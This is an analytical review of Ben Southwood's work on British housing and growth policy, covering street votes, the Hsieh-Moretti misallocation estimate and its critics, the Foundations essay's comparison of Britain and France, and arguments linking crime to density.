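Matthew Carmona, a professor of planning at University College London whom Hughes and Southwood thank in their acknowledgements, thinks street votes are "largely a distraction". In *'Right' analysis, wrong conclusions*, he agrees that Britain needs more homes and that suburbs could hold some of them. But he objects that many residents do not own their homes, that elderly people may not want to live on a building site for years, and that new residents need services that somebody has to plan. He also thinks owners would build at different times, leaving streets with a gap-toothed look. Georgian terraces were coherent because a powerful freeholder co-ordinated the builders and kept a long-term stake in the street.

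Hughes and Southwood anticipated several of these points by proposing payments to tenants and money for councils. Their proposal deals less well with the disruption of construction. An owner who votes no does not have to rebuild, but must live beside neighbours who do, and the higher value of the plot is of little use to someone who never intends to sell. There is also a real risk of an uneven street, where only some owners rebuild. Fitzroy Road avoided this only because the council made everyone build together, a condition that Hughes and Southwood consider too strict and would drop.

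Carmona's alternative is weaker. He points to Nuneaton, in Warwickshire, where owners with large plots already replace small houses with bigger ones through the ordinary planning system. But as he describes it, one large house replaces one small house, which adds floor space but no homes.

Owners could always ignore the new permission, but a landlord could pay tenants a year's rent and use it without their consent. *Nimbys are the real revolutionaries*, The Critic's report from the New Barnet street, joked that your house would come down only if enough of your neighbours voted for it. This is wrong about owners but closer to the truth for tenants.

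### Street votes in law

According to HTA Design's *Let streets vote to 'build beautiful' and create post-Covid housing boom*, the government had already backed street votes in its response to an official commission on beauty in building. Parliament then included them in the *Levelling-up and Regeneration Act 2023*, which became law that October. Section 106 lets a group of residents start the process for a "street vote development order", which grants planning permission on their street. The minister, not the council, makes the order. The Act leaves to later regulations most of the details that Hughes and Southwood had worked out, including who can propose a plan.

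The government never made those regulations. Section 106 took effect on 31 January 2024, but mainly as a power to write them, according to *Provisions coming into force on 31st January 2024*. The housing department had already opened a six-week consultation, DLUHC's *Street Vote Development Orders Consultation* (2023), which left almost every aspect of the system open, as the law firm Irwin Mitchell noted in *Betwixt, Bothered and Bewildered*. The Local Government Association had concerns in principle about the orders, and NALC, which represents parish and town councils, opposed them because they would undermine local plans.

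Labour has given several different answers on street votes since it won power in July 2024. In April 2025 the government was keeping them "under review", according to a ministerial reply in Parallel Parliament's *Road Signs and Markings* (2025). Parallel Parliament's *Planning Permission* (2025) records that in July it had "no intention" of bringing them into effect. In October the housing minister, Matthew Pennycook, told Parliament that "no final decision has been taken". By January 2026 he was instead consulting on changes to national planning policy to encourage denser suburbs, according to Parallel Parliament's *Housing* (2026).

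In May 2026 a legal guide, Lexis+'s *Street Vote Development Orders in England*, still described the provisions as in force only for limited purposes. Residents cannot apply without regulations, so it appears that no street has used the Act. Carmona predicted that the provisions would be little used, which is true so far, but his prediction has not been tested because residents have been unable to apply.

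Hughes and Southwood point out that residents could already do much the same with a neighbourhood development order, a planning permission that local people approve in a referendum. Few have done so, because it requires setting up a neighbourhood forum and campaigning among thousands of households. Councils could also hold a local poll and then grant permission themselves, though Wokingham Borough Council, when asked, had no plans to do so.

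### Road pricing and carbon emissions

Under Hughes and Southwood's street votes proposal, a rebuilt property would get at most one parking permit, however many homes it contained, so they expected the policy to work first in places with good public transport. They also wanted road pricing to make buses faster.

*A New Deal for Drivers*, which Policy Exchange lists among Southwood's publications, argues for road pricing from the driver's point of view. Someone who joins a busy road slows down everyone behind them but pays nothing for the delay. Charging more at busy times encourages people with less urgent journeys to travel later or take the bus, so everyone else moves faster. A commuter who pays £3 and saves 20 minutes is better off if an hour of their time is worth more than £9. Policy Exchange argues that such a scheme could win public support, but drivers who value their time less, or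 cannot change their hours, would lose out unless they got some of the money back.

*Planning for Net Zero*, also on the Policy Exchange list, is about the connection between building more homes and cutting carbon emissions. *Strong Suburbs* shows how building can both reduce and increase emissions. People in denser streets drive less, and new homes need less heating than old bungalows. But materials and construction can account for half of a new building's lifetime carbon impact, so replacing a bungalow also causes emissions. Hughes and Southwood would make builders offset any emissions they cannot avoid.

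### The look of new buildings

Southwood believes that many objections to building are pretexts. In a Works in Progress podcast with Bowman and Hughes, he gives the example of HS2, the high-speed railway between London and Birmingham, which had to build a £120 million tunnel to protect about 300 bats. That is £400,000 per bat, even if every one of them would otherwise have died. He argues that people who really cared about bats would give the money to a bat charity, which could protect far more of them. The transcript does not label the speakers, but another presenter credits "Ben" with the word "pretextual" straight after this argument.

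He nevertheless supports rules on design. He says about 80 per cent of the public expect a new building to look worse than the one it replaces, and that people who rank hospitals by appearance put them roughly in order of age. He accepts that parking, light or worries about who might move in often matter more in a dispute over a single site, but he thinks looks matter more to how people feel about development across the country. He also thinks campaigners for more housing can make a deal over design and still get lots of homes built, but doubts the same is true of a deal over union labour or stricter environmental rules.

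The evidence that design rules work is weaker. The presenters themselves mention that Hampstead, Clerkenwell and Victorian Chicago turned out well with little or no design control. They offer mostly anecdotal evidence that attractive buildings win political support, such as the warm response on Twitter to AI-generated pictures of Victorian-style flats for an expansion of Cambridge.

*Provably Popular Homes*, another report listed on Southwood's Policy Exchange page, calls for a new polling system to establish whether the public likes new buildings. It came out after he had left his job there, and followed the government's announcement in 2024 that it would remove the words "beauty" and "beautiful" from national planning policy. Hughes and Southwood think the public's taste often differs from that of planners and architects, and polls would give it more weight. But a poll about a building's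 appearance cannot show whether the neighbours will accept its height or the extra cars.

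## Essays on how building restrictions hold back growth

Southwood's housing proposals assume that Britain loses a lot by building so little, a case he makes in two long essays. In *The housing theory of everything* (Works in Progress, 2021), he, Bowman and Myers argue that a shortage of homes where people want to live worsens slow growth, inequality, obesity, climate change and falling birth rates. *Foundations* (2024), which he wrote with Hughes and Bowman, extends the argument to transport and energy to explain why Britain's economy has stagnated.

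### From scarce homes to lower productivity

Like *Strong Suburbs*, the 2021 essay starts from the gap between building costs and sale prices. In the most expensive Western cities, homes sell for two to four times what they cost to build. Builders would normally add homes until competition closed the gap, so Bowman, Myers and Southwood treat it as a rough measure of how much restrictions add to the price. The measure is very rough, because land in the middle of a successful city would be expensive under any rules.

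American history gives the claim better support. Glaeser and Gyourko (2025) point out that the United States had 36 million homes in 1950 and added 50 million over the next three decades. The growth rate in the 1980s and 1990s was more than a third lower than in the 1970s. If demand alone had pushed up prices, building should have risen too.

Louie, Mondragon and Wieland (2025), in *Response to Furth (2025)*, defend a finding that conflicts with the essay's argument. Between 2000 and 2020, a given amount of income growth in an American city went with the same growth in house prices, and the same growth in the number of homes, whether economists rated the city's housing supply as flexible or constrained. Salim Furth objects that a city's total income depends partly on how many people it has room for, and that the very large cities matter most. His second point is relevant because the essay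 is mainly about places like New York and San Francisco. Even so, the link from building rules to prices is less settled than the essay suggests.

Expensive housing keeps people out of cities where they would produce more. Economists use the term agglomeration for the gain from having many people and firms close together. Bowman, Myers and Southwood put this gain at 2 per cent or more per worker for each doubling of a city's size, though only in cities with plenty of educated workers. People who do move to these cities are also less productive than they could be, because the assistants and plumbers who would save them time cannot afford to live nearby.

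Duranton and Puga (2023), in *Urban Growth and Its Aggregate Implications*, estimate that the elasticity of earnings with respect to city population is about 0.04 in the short term and 0.08 once workers have had time to learn from those around them. This means:

gain from doubling a city = 2^0.04 − 1 ≈ 2.8% at first, and 2^0.08 − 1 ≈ 5.7% later

This is the best-supported part of the essay. It cites a Spanish study which found that people who moved to large cities kept some of their extra earnings after leaving, which suggests that they had learned something there. But housing and commuting costs also rise with a city's population (Duranton and Puga estimate an elasticity of about 0.07), and they offset much of the gain. Some of the wage gap between cities also exists because able people choose to live in the same places. The next million people to move to San Francisco may be less suited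 to writing software than the people already there. In Market Urbanism's *An Autopsy of Hsieh & Moretti (2019)?* (2023), Furth mentions a study that attributed two-thirds of the wage gap to this sorting in one draft and about half in another.

The essay makes a similar argument about invention. In 2007 ten American cities with less than a tenth of the population produced 70 per cent of computer science patents. That figure shows how concentrated inventors are, but it doesn't measure how much clustering increases their output. Better evidence comes from inventors who patent more after moving to bigger clusters, although ambitious people may be more likely to move just as their careers take off.

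### Hsieh and Moretti's estimate of lost output

The essay's best-known figure comes from *Housing Constraints and Spatial Misallocation* (2019), by the economists Hsieh and Moretti. According to the essay, US GDP would be 8.9 per cent higher and average pay $8,775 a year higher if New York, San Francisco and San Jose loosened their building rules to the level of a typical American city.

Hsieh and Moretti model 220 metropolitan areas between 1964 and 2009. How well off a worker is in a given city (V) depends on the wage (W), local amenities such as the weather (Z) and the price of housing (P):

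V = W × Z ÷ P^β

Here β is the share of spending that goes on housing, about a third. Workers move until no city would leave them better off than any other, so firms in expensive cities have to pay more to keep them. These firms hire only people who produce enough to justify the higher wage. Someone who moves from a cheap city to an expensive one therefore produces more, and the country loses output when housing costs prevent the move.

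The price of housing depends in turn on the number of workers in the city (L):

P = P̄ × L^γ

P̄ is fixed for each city, and γ is high where geography or regulation makes building difficult. Hsieh and Moretti lower γ in the three cities to its value under the median city's regulations, keep the amount of land the same, and recalculate where everyone would live. In their calculation, annual growth rises from 0.795 to 1.49 per cent.

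In this version, Hsieh and Moretti assume that people will move for the slightest gain. When they allow for attachment to particular places, GDP rises by 3.7 per cent and average pay by $3,685. They put the smaller figures in their introduction, but Bowman, Myers and Southwood quote only the larger ones.

Both GDP figures contain a mistake. In *Hsieh-Moretti on Housing Regulation*, published on Bet On It, the economist Bryan Caplan compounded the paper's growth rates over the 45 years it covers and got much bigger gains.

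| Assumption | GDP gain in the paper | GDP gain its growth rates imply |
|---|---|---|
| People move for any gain | 8.9% | 36% |
| People are attached to places | 3.7% | 14% |

Hsieh and Moretti accepted the correction, so the essay's figure looked, if anything, too low. Then Brian Greaney of the University of Washington found problems with the model itself. His comment in the same journal as the original paper, *Housing Constraints and Spatial Misallocation* (2026), reports errors in the computer code. With those errors fixed, looser building rules reduce American output in the model. Greaney also shows that the results depend on the unit used to count people.

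For example, suppose a city has 5 per cent of a national workforce of 150 million, and deregulation cuts γ from 0.8 to 0.4. If L is measured in millions of workers, it equals 7.5, and L^γ falls from 5.0 to 2.2, so housing gets cheaper, as it should. But Hsieh and Moretti set the whole workforce equal to 1, so L is 0.05, and the same deregulation raises L^γ from 0.09 to 0.30, which more than triples the price of housing.

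Greaney fixes this by measuring each city's population relative to its 1970 level, a ratio that is the same in any unit. With this change, deregulating the three cities raises national output by 0.02 per cent, according to Market Urbanism.

Hsieh rejects the criticism in a response that Caplan published on Bet On It as *Hsieh Replies to Greaney*. According to Furth, Hsieh argues that the unit stops mattering once wages and prices in all cities adjust to one another, but does not answer the alleged coding errors. In the lecture slides *Housing Constraints and Spatial Misallocation*, Takahashi (2025) works through the equations and agrees with Greaney about the units. They stop mattering only if γ is the same in every city, and the paper Greaney criticises is about how γ differs between cities.

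Greaney's figure may be too low. A reader of Caplan's blog pointed out that if 5 per cent of Americans moved somewhere they earned 5 per cent more, output would rise by 0.25 per cent, more than ten times Greaney's figure. Neither version of the model includes agglomeration, so new arrivals can only lower a city's wages. Greaney's result is therefore weak evidence about agglomeration, the mechanism that Bowman, Myers and Southwood care about most, but it does mean that the 8.9 per cent figure is no longer good evidence for their essay.

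Duranton and Puga's model does include agglomeration, and the essay's largest numbers come from an early version of it: a New York of over 40 million people and average incomes about 25 per cent higher. The working paper's results, listed in Marginal Revolution's *Urban growth and its aggregate implications* (2020), assume that planning rules disappear altogether, in which case Philadelphia grows to 38 million. The essay does not mention another result, that existing New Yorkers lose 13 per cent of their consumption, which would help to explain why they oppose new building. The Mercatus Center notes that cities in the model stop at 40 million only because Duranton and Puga impose an arbitrary cap.

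The published paper models a more modest change, in which seven large cities relax their rules and New York grows by 38 per cent. National output rises by 7.95 per cent, but consumption rises by only 2.16 per cent, because bigger cities also bring higher housing and commuting costs. A 2 per cent gain in living standards from changing the rules in seven cities would still be large. In an earlier article, *The Economic Implications of Housing Supply* (2018), Glaeser and Gyourko also put the loss at 2 per cent of output or more, but they borrow from Hsieh and Moretti's approach and warn that the answer depends heavily on the model.

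### Inequality, families, health and climate

Bowman, Myers and Southwood illustrate the effect of building restrictions on inequality with the example of a cleaner in Alabama. In 1960 she could move to New York and be 70 per cent better off after paying rent. By 2010 New York wages for the same work were only 28 per cent higher, and rent more than cancelled out the gain, though lawyers could still afford to move. Peter Ganong and Daniel Shoag, cited in the essay, connect this change with a slowdown in how fast poor states catch up with rich ones, from about 2 per cent a year before 1980 to 1 per cent since. The mechanism is plausible and the timing fits, but other changes around 1980, including the decline of manufacturing jobs, may also have contributed.

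The evidence on births is weaker than the essay suggests. It cites a study which found that a 10 per cent rise in house prices went with a 1.3 per cent fall in births, and concludes that there has been a "massive reduction" across the West. But it also cites an estimate that rising housing costs led to 157,000 fewer births in the UK between 1996 and 2014, which is under 9,000 a year, or a little over 1 per cent of all births.

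The link between building restrictions and obesity is the most speculative. About 35 per cent of Americans are obese, compared with under 5 per cent of Japanese. Only 12 per cent of trips in Tokyo are by car or other private motor vehicle, compared with 85 per cent in Los Angeles, so people in Tokyo walk more. But the American obesity rate was 10 per cent in the early 1960s, when many Americans already lived in suburbs and drove. Southwood and his co-authors say that "no one is sure" why it rose, and mention processed food and the decline of smoking. Manhattan's low rate may also reflect who can afford to live there.

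The climate argument is stronger, because the connection between driving and emissions is direct. Transport emits 5.22 tonnes of carbon dioxide per person in the United States and 1.63 in Japan, a difference that makes up about half of the total emissions gap between the two countries. Some of that difference comes from cheaper American petrol and bigger cars, which more building would not change.

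The essay also suggests that housing shortages may have contributed to the 2008 financial crisis, the spread of Covid and the vote for Brexit. It is open to the objection that it attributes too much to one cause. Peter Curry (2021), in *5 October 2021. Housing*, gives a more modest version of the thesis, that shortages are at least partly to blame for many major problems. Bowman, Myers and Southwood do say that the shortage "makes them all worse", not that it causes them all, and they rule out a single explanation for obesity. But they end by saying that housing shortages may be the biggest problem of the era, which would require the effects to be large. They have good evidence of large effects on productivity and regional inequality, but much less for the other problems.

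### *Foundations* and the comparison with France

*Foundations*, from September 2024, makes a narrower claim, that Britain's productivity has grown slowly because the state has "banned" the investments the country needs most. British productivity grew by 5.8 per cent between 2010 and 2019, compared with 9.6 per cent in France. Southwood and his colleagues calculate that it would now be about a quarter higher if it had followed its 1979–2008 trend.

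Southwood and his colleagues use France as their main evidence because it seems to do so much else wrong. A French employer has to spend nearly €138,000 for a worker to take home about €61,000, while a British employer has to spend under €98,000. French unions are strong and strikes are common. Yet French workers produce more per hour than British workers, and income per person is about the same in both countries only because the French work fewer hours. Southwood and his colleagues argue that France makes up for its mistakes by building more.

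| | Britain | France |
|---|---|---|
| Homes | Under 30 million | About 37 million |
| Families with second homes | 800,000 | 3.4 million |
| Electricity generated per person | 4,800 kWh | 7,300 kWh |
| Tram networks | 7 | 29 |
| High-speed rail opened since 1980 | 67 miles | 1,740 miles |
| Motorways | About 4,000 km | Nearly 12,000 km |
| Investment as a share of GDP, 2022 | 19% | 26% |

The housing figures at the start of Southwood and his colleagues' essay slightly overstate the difference between Britain and France. Second homes account for more than a third of the gap, and holiday homes don't provide the economic benefits of people living and working near each other. France also needs more motorway because it has over twice Britain's land area.

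The link between investment and productivity is well supported. Resolution Foundation's *Mountain climbing* (2026) puts French output per hour 10 per cent above Britain's and finds that low British investment explains the whole gap. This does not show that planning rules caused the low investment. In London Business School's *Britain's investment crisis is self-inflicted*, the economist Richard Portes blames cuts to public investment after 2008, uncertainty over Brexit and constant changes of policy, although he also thinks Britain over-regulates infrastructure. *Foundations* anticipates two of these explanations, arguing that austerity was at least as severe elsewhere in Europe and that official forecasters expect Brexit to reduce productivity by 4 per cent, a fraction of the shortfall. More than 80 per cent of British investment is also private, which makes austerity a weaker explanation,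 but private firms also invest less when they cannot predict policy.

### Why building costs so much

Southwood and colleagues trace the housing shortage to the Town and Country Planning Act of 1947. Before the Act, councils that refused permission to build had to compensate the landowner, and they collected more local tax when building went ahead. The Act removed the duty to compensate, and other reforms of the time took away much of the tax gain, which left councils with little reason to approve new building.

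"Foundations" makes a similar argument about infrastructure. HS2 is costing £396 million a mile, over eight times as much as the French line between Tours and Bordeaux. British tramways cost two and a half times as much per mile as French ones. The planning application for the Lower Thames Crossing, a road tunnel east of London, cost £297 million. That is under £5 for each person in Britain, so few voters notice. French cities usually pay half the cost of their own tramways, so their councils try hard to keep it down.

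To support this, *Foundations* compares the two phases of Edinburgh's tramway. The Scottish government provided most of the original budget for the first phase, which went far over budget. The city borrowed against future fares to fund the second, which cost about 30 per cent less per mile. But the builders of the second phase could also learn from the first, so this is weak evidence about funding. The low cost of British roads is better evidence, since far more people use them and want them finished.

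On energy, the essay reports that industrial electricity prices rose by 153 per cent after inflation between 2004 and 2021. By then the largest British users were paying 13.79p per kilowatt-hour, while the largest French users paid 6.62p. Southwood and colleagues blame the growth of wind and solar power, including the cost of subsidies, now over £10 billion a year, longer transmission lines, balancing the grid and back-up power stations for calm weeks. They acknowledge that fuel costs matter too, because gas usually sets the wholesale price. They would prefer nuclear power stations, which South Korea builds for about a sixth of the British cost by repeating the same design eight to twelve times.

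"Foundations" gives much less detail on remedies than on causes. It recommends that Britain remove the barriers to private building, make whoever approves a project pay part of its cost, and either simplify nuclear approvals or hire Korean builders. France is an awkward model for private building because a state-owned company built its reactors.

### Critics and influence

Roblog's *Foundations* (2024) accepts the account of Britain's failure to build but doubts the "libertarian" remedy of simply removing red tape. In *A quick reaction to Foundations*, a sympathetic reader asked whether Britain might also learn from the Biden administration's industrial policy.

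*Without Foundation*, a long reply from a newsletter on energy networks, makes a more specific objection. It argues that Britain's privatised utilities borrowed heavily but used the money to increase payments to shareholders instead of building, and now have too much debt to invest. Planning reform would make new pipes and power lines cheaper, but it would not be enough, because a company with no room to borrow still could not pay for them. This is a serious problem for an essay that credits privatisation with reviving British investment.

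In *Built on Sand*, the economic historian Jim Tomlinson (2025) singles out the essay's claim that Britain's mistakes are "mundane and straightforward" to fix. He opens with H. L. Mencken's line about solutions that are simple, neat and wrong, and advises Labour to be wary of the essay's analysis and recommendations. He has a point about the tone, since Southwood and colleagues themselves describe decades of failed attempts to make councils permit more homes, which suggests that the politics, at least, are not simple.

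Tomlinson also thinks the essay's views resonate with the Labour government. But *Foundations* acknowledges that Labour was already promising to build more, and quotes a government paper's complaint that the environmental assessment for one nuclear power station is over 30 times as long as Shakespeare's complete works. It is therefore hard to attribute any particular policy of 2025 or 2026 to the essay. Labour has not acted on street votes, the proposal most closely associated with Southwood.

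### Crime and density

Southwood also thinks that crime holds back growth by making cities less dense. Scott Alexander summarised the argument on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, in a November 2024 discussion of the costs and benefits of punishing criminals. When a city is dangerous, people move to the suburbs, where homes are further apart. This makes housing more expensive and weakens agglomeration, so crime causes part of the housing crisis and part of the slowdown in growth. According to Alexander, Southwood claims that this effect may outweigh all the other costs and benefits of punishment.

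That is a very strong claim, and whether it holds depends on building rules. If a safer city cannot add homes, few of the extra people who want to live there will be able to, and most of the benefit will go to landlords and owners. Lower crime would increase density mainly in cities that have empty homes, such as Detroit, or that allow construction. The argument also does not necessarily favour longer prison sentences, which people worried about crime usually demand. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten noted evidence that extra policing reduces crime many times more effectively than prison.

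Some evidence suggests that density itself affects safety. In *Ambient Density and Urban Crime*, Lafrogne-Joussier and Rollet (2025) used smartphone data to measure how many people were in a neighbourhood at a given time. They found that more people meant more reported crimes but a lower risk for each person. If so, people who leave a dangerous area increase the risk for those who stay, which would make the effect Southwood describes larger.

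### Essays under his own name

The essays Southwood wrote alone for the magazine are mostly about science and politics. In *Scientific slowdown is not inevitable*, he disputes the idea that researchers have already picked the "low-hanging fruit" and that the remaining discoveries will all be very difficult. His paper with Cowen had leaned towards blaming research institutions instead. *The Rise and Fall of the Industrial R&D Lab* (2020) is about why the golden age of one such institution, the large company laboratory, ended so quickly. The best-known example is Bell Labs, where the transistor was invented. Bell Labs also appears in *The housing theory of everything*, as a building designed to make everyone bump into everyone else.

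In *Losing my religion*, the most personal of these essays, Southwood (May 2026) describes how he became a libertarian at 17, treated libertarianism as a faith to defend and spread, and later came to value democracy instead. He calls himself "a natural fanatic", whose instinct is that any true principle must be true without limit. If people have property rights, for example, those rights must be absolute. His housing proposals had already moved towards democracy with the idea of street votes.
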